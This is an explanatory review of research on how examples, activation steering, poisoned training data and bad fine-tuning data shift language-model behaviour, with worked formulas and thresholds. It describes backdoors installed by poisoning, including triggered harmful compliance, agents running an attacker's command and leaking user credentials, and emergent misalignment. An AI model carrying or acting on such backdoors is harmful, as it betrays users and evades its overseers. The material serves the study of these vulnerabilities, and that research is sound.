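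If the demonstrated task starts with a probability of 1%, and each example has a likelihood of 0.9 under that task and 0.6 under the alternative, each example multiplies the task's odds by 1.5. The task becomes more probable than the alternative at the twelfth example. Some examples are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues multiply the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient.

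Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small models trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources. They fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law's average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 and 0.114 for two other formulas. On seven real models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, all four formulas fitted about equally well, with errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The researchers therefore conclude that the Bayesian reading is compatible with how language models behave, but do not claim to have proved it.

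They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples the inferred probability of the unsafe task still approached its maximum. This agrees with the finding that safety training moves the start of the curve without reducing the exponent. The training may therefore mask a behaviour that the model can still produce. That interpretation depends on whether the fitted constant is really a prior, and formulas without a prior fit the same data.

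### One formula for examples and steering

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to steering. Its model compares a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, with its complement c′, every other way of behaving. The log-odds of c are its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the prompt.

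To derive the evidence term, they assume that each answer that conflicts with a concept lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. If all N examples match the persona, c has no conflicts and c′ has N, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. Real models learn more slowly than this as the prompt gets longer. To allow for that, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds only A/n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. The total is then

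A(1 + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α)) ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1 − α)

For example, when α is 0.5, 64 examples provide only twice as much evidence as 16. This discount is based on observed learning curves, not derived from Bayes' rule, which would make α zero, as it is in the law of Arora and colleagues.

The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis. If the log-odds of c depend linearly on how far the activations lie along the concept's direction, adding m times that direction raises them by the same amount, am, on every prompt. In Bayesian terms, that is a change in the prior. The complete formula is

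log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The experimenter chooses the steering strength m and the number of examples N, and fits the other four quantities to the data. The constant a is the effect of one unit of steering, b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly further examples lose value. The signs vary between the paper's equations, but with the ordinary sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), higher log-odds mean a higher probability.

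The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which c becomes as likely as c′, so that the log-odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero gives γN^(1−α) = −(am + b), and therefore

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This requires γ to be positive and am + b to be negative. If am + b is already positive, the persona dominates without any examples. Suppose that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The crossover is then at (4/0.5)² = 64 examples without steering, 36 at a strength of 1 and 16 at a strength of 2. These are the probabilities of an answer that matches the persona:

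| Examples N | No steering (m = 0) | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 16 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 36 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 64 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 100 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The first unit of steering replaces 28 examples and the second replaces 20, although both add the same amount to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues describe the crossover as a boundary between two phases and warn that a slight change in context or steering can suddenly shift behaviour. In the formula, however, the boundary is just the steepest point of the sigmoid.

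These studies often plot the number of examples on a logarithmic axis, where a behaviour that starts out rarer also seems to increase more abruptly. Doubling the number of examples from the crossover, where the probability is 50%, raises it to 84% without steering but only to 70% at a steering strength of 2. The same mechanism can produce both rises.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments used five sets of 1,000 questions, three about the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and two about nihilistic views. Each question asks whether the model would say a given statement. "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that always gave the same answer would match the persona only half the time. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with 25 different numbers of examples, from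 0 to 128, and a range of steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sets of examples.

They fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, then repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, refitted the formula and predicted the missing results. On Llama, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Results for the other two models were similar, except that the correlation for crossover points on Qwen was 0.91. For Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, the correlation for behaviour was also 0.98, and the model began to match the persona after only a few examples.

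These results are good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up. All the curves for one model and persona share the same γ and α, so if steering had changed how fast the model learned from examples, the predictions for the missing strengths would have been poor. The correlation is weaker evidence for the exact form of the curve, because behaviour ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, and many S-shaped formulas would correlate strongly with data like that. Most of the missing strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit. Bigelow and colleagues never left out the larger numbers of examples, so they did not test whether behaviour with a few examples can predict behaviour with many.

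The formula and the power law of Anil and colleagues give different predictions for very long prompts. With the constants in the table and no steering, the formula gives a loss of 0.69 at 64 examples, 0.018 at 256 and 0.000006 at 1,024. A power law with K = 0 through the first two values would give 0.0005 at 1,024, almost 80 times as much. The corresponding probabilities, 99.9994% and 99.95%, would look identical on a plot, so only log-probabilities from very long prompts could show which formula is right.

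The exponent α may also partly reflect averaging across questions. Suppose that every question starts at log-odds of −4, and that each example adds 1 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The log-odds then rise linearly on every question. But the log-odds of the average probability rise by 3.0 over the first four examples and by only 1.3 over the next sixteen, as if later examples had less effect. Fitting a separate curve to each question would show how much of the discount is not due to averaging.

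The formula failed in two situations. Steering beyond a certain strength, which differed between personas, disrupted the model and returned the probability to 50% however many examples the prompt contained. On Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or that their vector may not have captured it.

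The derivation of the steering term also relies on the doubtful assumption that the directions for different concepts are independent. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering towards sadness also affects how strongly a model represents anger. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the additive formula to plan training, but only within a "local regime" in which the interventions have predictable effects.

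### Does b measure a disposition?

A value of −4 for b just means a starting rate of 1.8%, which an experimenter could measure directly from the logits of "Yes" and "No". The fitted value may even be less accurate than a direct measurement, because the curve is fitted to the whole range of doses.

Calling b a prior over personas is a stronger claim. It implies that the model has a standing expectation about which character it is playing, which would also affect its behaviour elsewhere. A model with a higher b for psychopathy should then give more callous answers to open-ended questions too. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, since they measured only Yes or No answers and sentiment labels.

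Some evidence suggests that a fitted prior can correspond to something real. In Arora and colleagues' artificial data, the five sources were equally common, and the Bayesian law recovered roughly equal priors. But the estimates were closer to equal when each example was longer. A true prior would not depend on the length of the examples that follow it, so the fitted constant must also absorb some of the law's errors. Anil and colleagues found that changing the layout of the examples moved the start of the power law but left its slope almost unchanged. If that starting point reflects a prior, the prior is specific to one kind of prompt and is not a fixed property of the model.

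The crossover point is not a pure measure either, because it depends on γ as well as b. If γ were 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the example above, the crossover would move from 64 examples to 256 with no change in the starting rate. Narcissism had a late crossover on Llama and also responded weakly to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism examples carried a weaker signal of the persona. A late crossover can therefore result from uninformative examples rather than an unusually low starting rate.

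### Would copying or learning give the same curve?

The Bayesian account assumes that the model already has the concept and that the examples select it. Researchers call this task recognition. In task learning, the model instead learns a new relation between questions and answers from the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.

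Task learning can produce much the same curve. Bigelow and colleagues applied their formula to the swapped sentiment labels from Agarwal and colleagues, where the model has to learn an arbitrary new labelling. The correlation on held-out data was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also swapped labels and found that models with quite different architectures learned the new associations along qualitatively similar curves. It is implausible that these models had a latent disposition to call good news bad, so a good fit to the formula cannot establish that a model had a disposition.

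A simple learned rule could also explain the results of the persona experiments. The models would normally reject the main personas, so a model could match most of the examples by giving the opposite of its usual answer. Questions on which the persona and the ordinary model agree would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that had adopted a psychopath persona would still say that Paris is in France, while a model that had learned to reverse its answers would deny it.

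Another useful test would mix examples for and against the persona, whereas every example in the main experiments matched it. The formula also applies to mixed prompts, where the evidence depends on the difference between the two counts, discounted for the total length of the prompt. With the constants used above, 48 matching and 16 conflicting examples should have the same effect as 16 matching examples alone, giving a probability of 12%. If a model mainly copied the latest examples, its behaviour would instead depend on the order of the examples.

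The best evidence on copying comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it unrelated questions. The same advice appeared either as demonstrations, with each piece written as the response to a sample prompt, or in documents for the model to consult. With the documents, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1%. With the demonstrations, it was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports.

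How the advice was framed mattered more than the question-and-answer format. The format had no effect when a label marked the answers as bad examples. An instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate of misaligned answers for documents from 0% to 68.0%. Without that instruction, even placing the advice in the assistant's own earlier turns made at most 4.8% of answers misaligned. The instruction produced no misaligned answers when the advice was safe. Gemini's misaligned answers therefore depended on both harmful content and a cue to continue the pattern.

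A Bayesian account can explain part of this result, because demonstrations are evidence about what the next answer should be like and a document containing bad advice is not. The weak effect of the assistant's own earlier turns is harder to explain, since those turns should be evidence about how that assistant behaves. In either case, γ measures both how informative the examples are and how far the model treats them as a pattern to follow. An experimenter who wants to attribute a curve to a disposition should therefore also show the model the same content as documents. If the behaviour increases only when the prompt presents the examples as something to continue, the model's readiness to continue a pattern accounts for part of the curve.

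Liu and colleagues also found a curve that the two-concept formula cannot produce. On Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, then weakened as the model refused more often. With a positive γ, the formula allows only a steady rise. A third concept could explain the fall. With several concepts, each one's probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood once for every example. The same mathematics explains why "rude" gave way to "cruel" under stronger steering. If a long run of reckless answers fits a manipulative prompt better than it fits a reckless assistant, recklessness will rise at first and then give way to refusal. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

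The effect was not found in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The finding that larger models learn faster from examples therefore does not mean that every newer model is more easily led into bad behaviour.

### Is there a belief behind the answer?

Bigelow and colleagues describe both interventions as changing a model's belief in a concept. That belief seems to concern which character the model should play, and it can change without affecting what the model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) varied the dose, the number of biographical facts in the prompt about an unnamed historical figure, from 0 to 32. Llama-3.3-70B adopted the persona more often as the number rose. But the output of a probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones changed little on falsehoods that the person would have believed, such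 as the claim that light travels through an ether.

The small shift that did occur was specific to the persona, since neutral facts or shuffled facts about other people did not reproduce it. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, though they acknowledge that their probe may track plausibility instead of belief. If their interpretation is right, a rising curve of persona answers is evidence that the model can play the part, but only weak evidence about its view of the world.

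Models may not follow Bayes' rule when they update. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' mathematical result depends on specific assumptions and does not cover arbitrary prompts. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models directly and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on information in a prompt, although step-by-step reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improved their performance. This is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' close fit, because that fit was to averages over many sets of examples. Earlier work that Filbry and colleagues cite found that models were Bayesian only on average over different orderings of the prompt.

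Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Answer, Different Future* that a model's belief has two parts, its current answer and its weight, which is how much new evidence it would take to change that answer. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. After one more head, an ideal observer with no initial preference would move to 60% in the first case but only 51% in the second.

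Li and colleagues gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters the results of 64 tosses, then added more tosses and measured how far the predictions moved. An ideal observer would give the first 64 results the same weight as 64 new ones. The models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 new results when the prompt listed every toss, and 9 to 151 when it stated only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, the figure was between 58 and 67 for both kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues propose that models estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count.

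In the formula, steering at a strength of 1 with 36 examples gives the same answer as 64 examples without steering. We therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether the two states are equivalent, which matters for the claim that steering changes a prior. To compare such states, Li and colleagues added a steering vector once, at the end of a list of tosses, then showed the models sixteen new tosses. Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12% of the steered change in its prediction and Qwen3-8B at most 24%, whereas each kept more than 40% of a similar change produced by real tosses. The steered change was still there after a neutral passage of the same length, so the new tosses had removed most of it.

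Steering applied continuously, as is usual, did shift the log-odds by a constant amount that new evidence could not remove, as the term am requires. In the two smaller models, then, the formula describes the effect of continuous steering well, but the steering does not leave a belief that lasts after it stops. In Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, 40% of the steered change remained after sixteen tosses when Li and colleagues added the vector at sixteen positions, compared with 29% of the natural difference. This may be because most of the model's layers carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, but Li and colleagues had no comparable model of the usual design to test this.

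## How many poisoned documents install a triggered behaviour?

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple triggered behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Other behaviours have needed between a few dozen and about a thousand examples.

Data poisoning means adding training examples meant to give a model an unwanted behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Before the poisoning, the model has no tendency to respond to the trigger in the intended way, so the dose-response curve of a backdoor starts from a known point.

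### From shares to numbers

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. An attacker who can edit part of the web controls some share of what a developer collects, and researchers assumed that more clean text would dilute the poison. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimated that someone who tampered with Wikipedia alone could control up to 0.27% of a typical dataset for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They poisoned 0.1% of the data in most of their experiments, on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. One backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger, and it survived their later training as chatbots. Another was meant to make them comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on safety after that training.

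For the gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues also lowered the share of poisoned tokens in tenfold steps to 0.0001%. The effect was clear from 0.001% upwards, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant 1 million poisoned tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number mattered. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same share would be 100 million poisoned tokens, a hundred times as many.

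Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained one model with each of three random seeds, which makes 72 models.

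The triggered behaviour was again producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as success because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

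The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the outcome had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Any cut-off can exaggerate a contrast, including this one between 100 and 250 documents. The perplexity scale exaggerates it further, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If normal text has a perplexity of 10, an increase of 50 corresponds to a rise in loss of 1.8, and an increase of 200 corresponds to a rise of only 3.0.

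### How constant is the number?

With only three doses tested, the onset dose could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could differ more than twofold between model sizes undetected. The curves recorded during training narrow this range. In the runs with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared after the models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, whatever their size.

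The main comparison increased model size and the amount of clean text together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual data help to rule this out, but only for the two smaller model sizes and over a fourfold range of data.

Experiments on a single model are a better test. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B from a published checkpoint at the halfway point. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

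Fine-tuning gave the same result over a wider range. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Under this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attacker needs only about three more for a dataset a hundred times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested, so the exact form should not be trusted far outside it.

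### Why clean data hardly dilutes the poison

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the association. Suppose every 50 poisoned documents add 2 to the log-odds of the triggered behaviour, which start at −6. The probability is then 12% after 100 poisoned documents and 98% after 250, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data. As in the earlier example with the same log-odds, the apparent threshold can arise without an abrupt change inside the model.

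Souly and colleagues suggest that whether a model learns the triggered behaviour depends on how many separate updates to its weights include poisoned examples. Each training step makes one update based on a batch of examples. In the Pythia experiments a batch held 1,024 examples, and poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any. When they made up a larger share of those batches, the model needed more of them in total.

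Batches with 50% poisoned examples needed slightly fewer steps than batches with 10%, so the extra examples within a batch had some effect. If only the number of updates mattered, both would have needed the same number of steps, and the denser batches would have used five times as many examples. In ordinary pretraining, a few hundred poisoned documents scattered over billions of tokens would mostly fall into different batches, so the number of documents would nearly equal the number of updates that include one.

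The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Souly and colleagues repeated the language-switching experiment by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they raised the learning rate sixteenfold, the number needed for a success rate above 80% fell from 90 to 20. The number is therefore constant only for a given training recipe.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. They calculate how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it shifts the input, as the poisoned share p shrinks. The required strength grows as p^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed in advance, but only as p^(−1/4) if the neuron can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Cutting p to a hundredth of its original value therefore requires a trigger 10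 times as strong with fixed features, but only about 3 times as strong with a learned feature.

This explains why dilution might matter little, but it does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. With the same 250 documents, the poisoned share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the smallest one, so under the theory the trigger would need to be about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and did not see the attack weaken. Seddik and Seddik tested their theory on artificial data and small images, where a trigger's strength has a natural definition. It is less clear how to define the strength of a phrase.

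### What later training does to a backdoor

Further training on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, but not at a predictable rate. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia in several ways until the backdoor's success rate was close to 100%, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds in runs that had started out equal. In one run it fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The success rates just after poisoning were too close to 100% to reveal these differences. To measure how firmly a model has learned an association, an experimenter therefore needs a second dose-response curve, with the amount of clean training as the dose.

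In the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, training on about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Training aimed at the behaviour itself worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the language-switching rate below 30%.

Clean training can also reveal a hidden backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. The models rarely did this straight after pretraining, when they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The behaviour appeared once clean fine-tuning had taught them that format.

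Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, so the tendency must have come from the pretraining data. This is an unusually clear case of a latent disposition, because the experimenters know when the model acquired it and what kept it from showing. Measuring only the pretrained model would have produced a nearly flat curve and underestimated the effect of the poison.

The same study shows limits to the constant-number result. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the final success rate for the largest model was 92.7% when the trigger was a certain kind of file path, but only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. For the rare string, poisoning 0.0005% of the data (2,500 documents) gave a success rate of 1.4%, and poisoning twenty times as much gave 0.8%. Each of these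 figures comes from a single training run, so the drop from 1.4% to 0.8% is probably noise.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had been through several further stages of training before the final test. But it shows that the figure of 250 documents does not hold for backdoors in general.

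Model size also mattered here. For the file-path trigger, the same dose gave success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% in the three models, from smallest to largest. All three had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the difference. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' main experiments had 13 billion.

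### What the threshold measures

The number of examples needed to install a backdoor mainly measures how quickly a model learns a new association, so a low number is not a sign that the model was already close to showing the triggered behaviour.

However, the model may already have been able to produce the response. Fewer than a hundred examples connected GPT-3.5 Turbo's existing ability to write German to a new cue, and that is too few to have taught it the language.

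In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned models to reply with a brief agreement, and nothing harmful, when a harmful request contained a trigger. With more than about 50 such examples, the models agreed almost every time. This threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

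The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, in up to about 80% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly agreed and then stopped, although it had learned the same association. The fine-tuning data contained no harmful content, so the Llama models must have drawn on abilities they already had. Fine-tuning may also have weakened their refusals in general, but harmful answers were about five times as common with the trigger as without it. In this experiment, the position of the threshold reflects learning, and the amount of harmful output above it is better evidence about the model's dispositions before fine-tuning.

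Clean data instead teaches the model when not to respond. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to send a user's credentials to an outsider once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Near this boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical doses ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

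Whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger depended on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 models with an installed backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. An experimenter who tested only triggered prompts would miss this difference and might mistake a general change in behaviour for a backdoor.

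These are the thresholds from the experiments that varied the amount of clean data:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Training | Range of data | Poisoned examples needed | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 | Souly and colleagues |
| German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | Souly and colleagues |
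| Agreement with a harmful request | Fine-tuning, mainly Llama models | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 | Tan, Huang and Li |
| Sending out credentials | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 | Pallakonda and colleagues |

These experiments don't establish that models are more disposed to speak German than to leak credentials, because they used different models, learning rates and definitions of success. The learning rate alone changed the threshold more than fourfold in GPT-3.5 Turbo. To compare dispositions, an experimenter would have to use the same recipe to train one model on several responses, only some of which it can already produce. If those familiar responses needed far fewer examples, the difference would be evidence about the model's repertoire. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

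### Poison without a trigger

The share of poisoned data matters more when clean and poisoned text disagree about the same thing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred one entity to another after promotional text had entered their training data. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points at shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. There was no sign of a threshold. About 40% of the strongest effect survived fine-tuning in this model, but less than 15% did in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models thus kept less of this preference, whereas the larger agents of Hu and colleagues showed more of the backdoor. (Harmful data can also change behaviour far beyond its own subject without any trigger, as in emergent misalignment.)

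Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, at larger poisoned shares than backdoor researchers use. It approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, C a constant and a the exponent. A curve of this kind has no natural onset dose.

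The exponent is informative because a smooth model should have an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, θ. Clean data favour θ = 0, and the loss on them rises by θ²/2 elsewhere. Poisoned data favour θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε)·θ²/2 + ε·(θ − 1)²/2

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the poison adds ε²/2 to the clean loss. That is 0.00005 at a share of 1% and 0.0002 at 2%. Doubling the share of poison quadruples the added loss. Doubling a weak dose of steering has the same effect, because both start from a minimum of the loss.

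Halder and colleagues prove this for any number of parameters, provided the losses are smooth and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. But the exponents they measured in language models were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, so at least one of the assumptions must fail.

Their explanation starts from rare, extreme examples that carry useful information. Limiting how much any one example counts can protect a learner from poison, but it loses some of this information. Suppose a limit of τ causes an error of 1/τ² from the lost information and an error of ετ from the poison, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the two errors are equal at τ = 10, where each is 1/100. If ε is 1 in 8,000, they are equal at τ = 20, where each is 1/400. Cutting the poison to an eighth therefore reduces the error to a quarter and the added loss, which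 depends on the square of the error, to a sixteenth. This corresponds to an exponent of 4/3. In the smooth model, the same cut would reduce the added loss to a sixty-fourth.

The exponent is fractional because the best limit depends on the amount of poison and grows without bound as that amount approaches zero. Nobody sets such a limit when training a language model, but Halder and colleagues propose that the length of training acts as one, because a model learns some directions in its weights so slowly that training ends before it finishes. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters but present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

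Early stopping could be a simpler explanation for a fractional exponent. If training stops before the model reaches its minimum on clean data, the added loss contains a term proportional to ε as well as the quadratic one. Over a narrow range of shares, their sum can look like a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. Halder and colleagues argue that early stopping cannot account for the exponents of their larger models. Measurements over a wider range would help to settle this, because the sum's slope on logarithmic axes would rise from 1 towards 2 as the share increased, while a true power law would keep the same slope.

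## How does broad misalignment grow with the share of bad training data?

On standard test questions, broad misalignment usually stays near zero until at least 25% of the fine-tuning data is bad. This threshold depends heavily on the questions. A model that looks harmless on standard questions may misbehave often when a prompt resembles its bad training examples, and its activations can change noticeably when only 5% of the data is bad.

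### The curve on standard questions

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of a dataset has to be correct to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and scored each model on 44 questions. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for subtly wrong health advice but only at 75% for insecure code. The higher threshold for code may be partly due to the scoring, because models trained on code sometimes reply with code, which the judge does not count as misaligned.

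*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) used the same model and number of examples but found that misalignment began at a much higher share of bad data. In finance, health and law, moral misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and insecure code had no noticeable effect on moral alignment at any share. According to the paper's abstract, 10 to 25% bad data does not harm moral alignment, but its discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers at low shares. The plotted results support the abstract.

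Sampling may explain part of the disagreement about health advice. Ouyang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 (greedy decoding), which would keep the rate of harmful answers flat until they became the most likely ones. The two studies also used different training examples and judges.

### Why the share alone does not predict the effect

When the total is fixed at 6,000, going from 5% to 25% bad data adds 1,200 bad examples and also removes 1,200 good ones. The resulting curve can't show which change mattered. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, kept the bad examples constant at 5,400 and interleaved benign ones, meaning that they spread ordinary requests with good answers evenly through the training data. These are the rates of misaligned answers for Qwen2.5-7B, with one training run per figure:

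| Benign examples added | Bad share of the mixture | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice | Insecure code | Bad answers to medical questions, after medical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| 54 | 99% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.9% | 1.4% | 51.6% |
| 270 | 95% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,080 | 83% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 51.3% |
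| 2,700 | 67% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 50.8% |

Just 54 benign examples removed about half of the broad misalignment from legal and security advice. The last column hardly changes, so the model learned to give bad medical advice equally well in every mixture. Incoherent answers became more common, rising from 23% to 33% for legal advice with 1,080 benign examples. But among coherent answers, the misalignment rate still fell from about 33% to 1%.

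In this experiment, broad misalignment had almost disappeared when 83% of the data was bad, whereas Wang and colleagues still found it when 25% of their health advice was bad. A likely reason is the type of benign data. Wang and colleagues diluted bad health advice with good health advice, which contains little information about how to answer questions on other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues used general requests, which were closer to the test questions. The models also differed, and their size may matter. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding 270 benign examples to the medical data left 11.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 4.4% in the smaller model.

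Measuring bad data by its share also means counting every bad example equally. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) questions this by examining which individual examples cause the misalignment. If a few examples have most of the influence, two datasets with the same share of bad examples could produce very different amounts of misalignment.

### Activations change before judged behaviour

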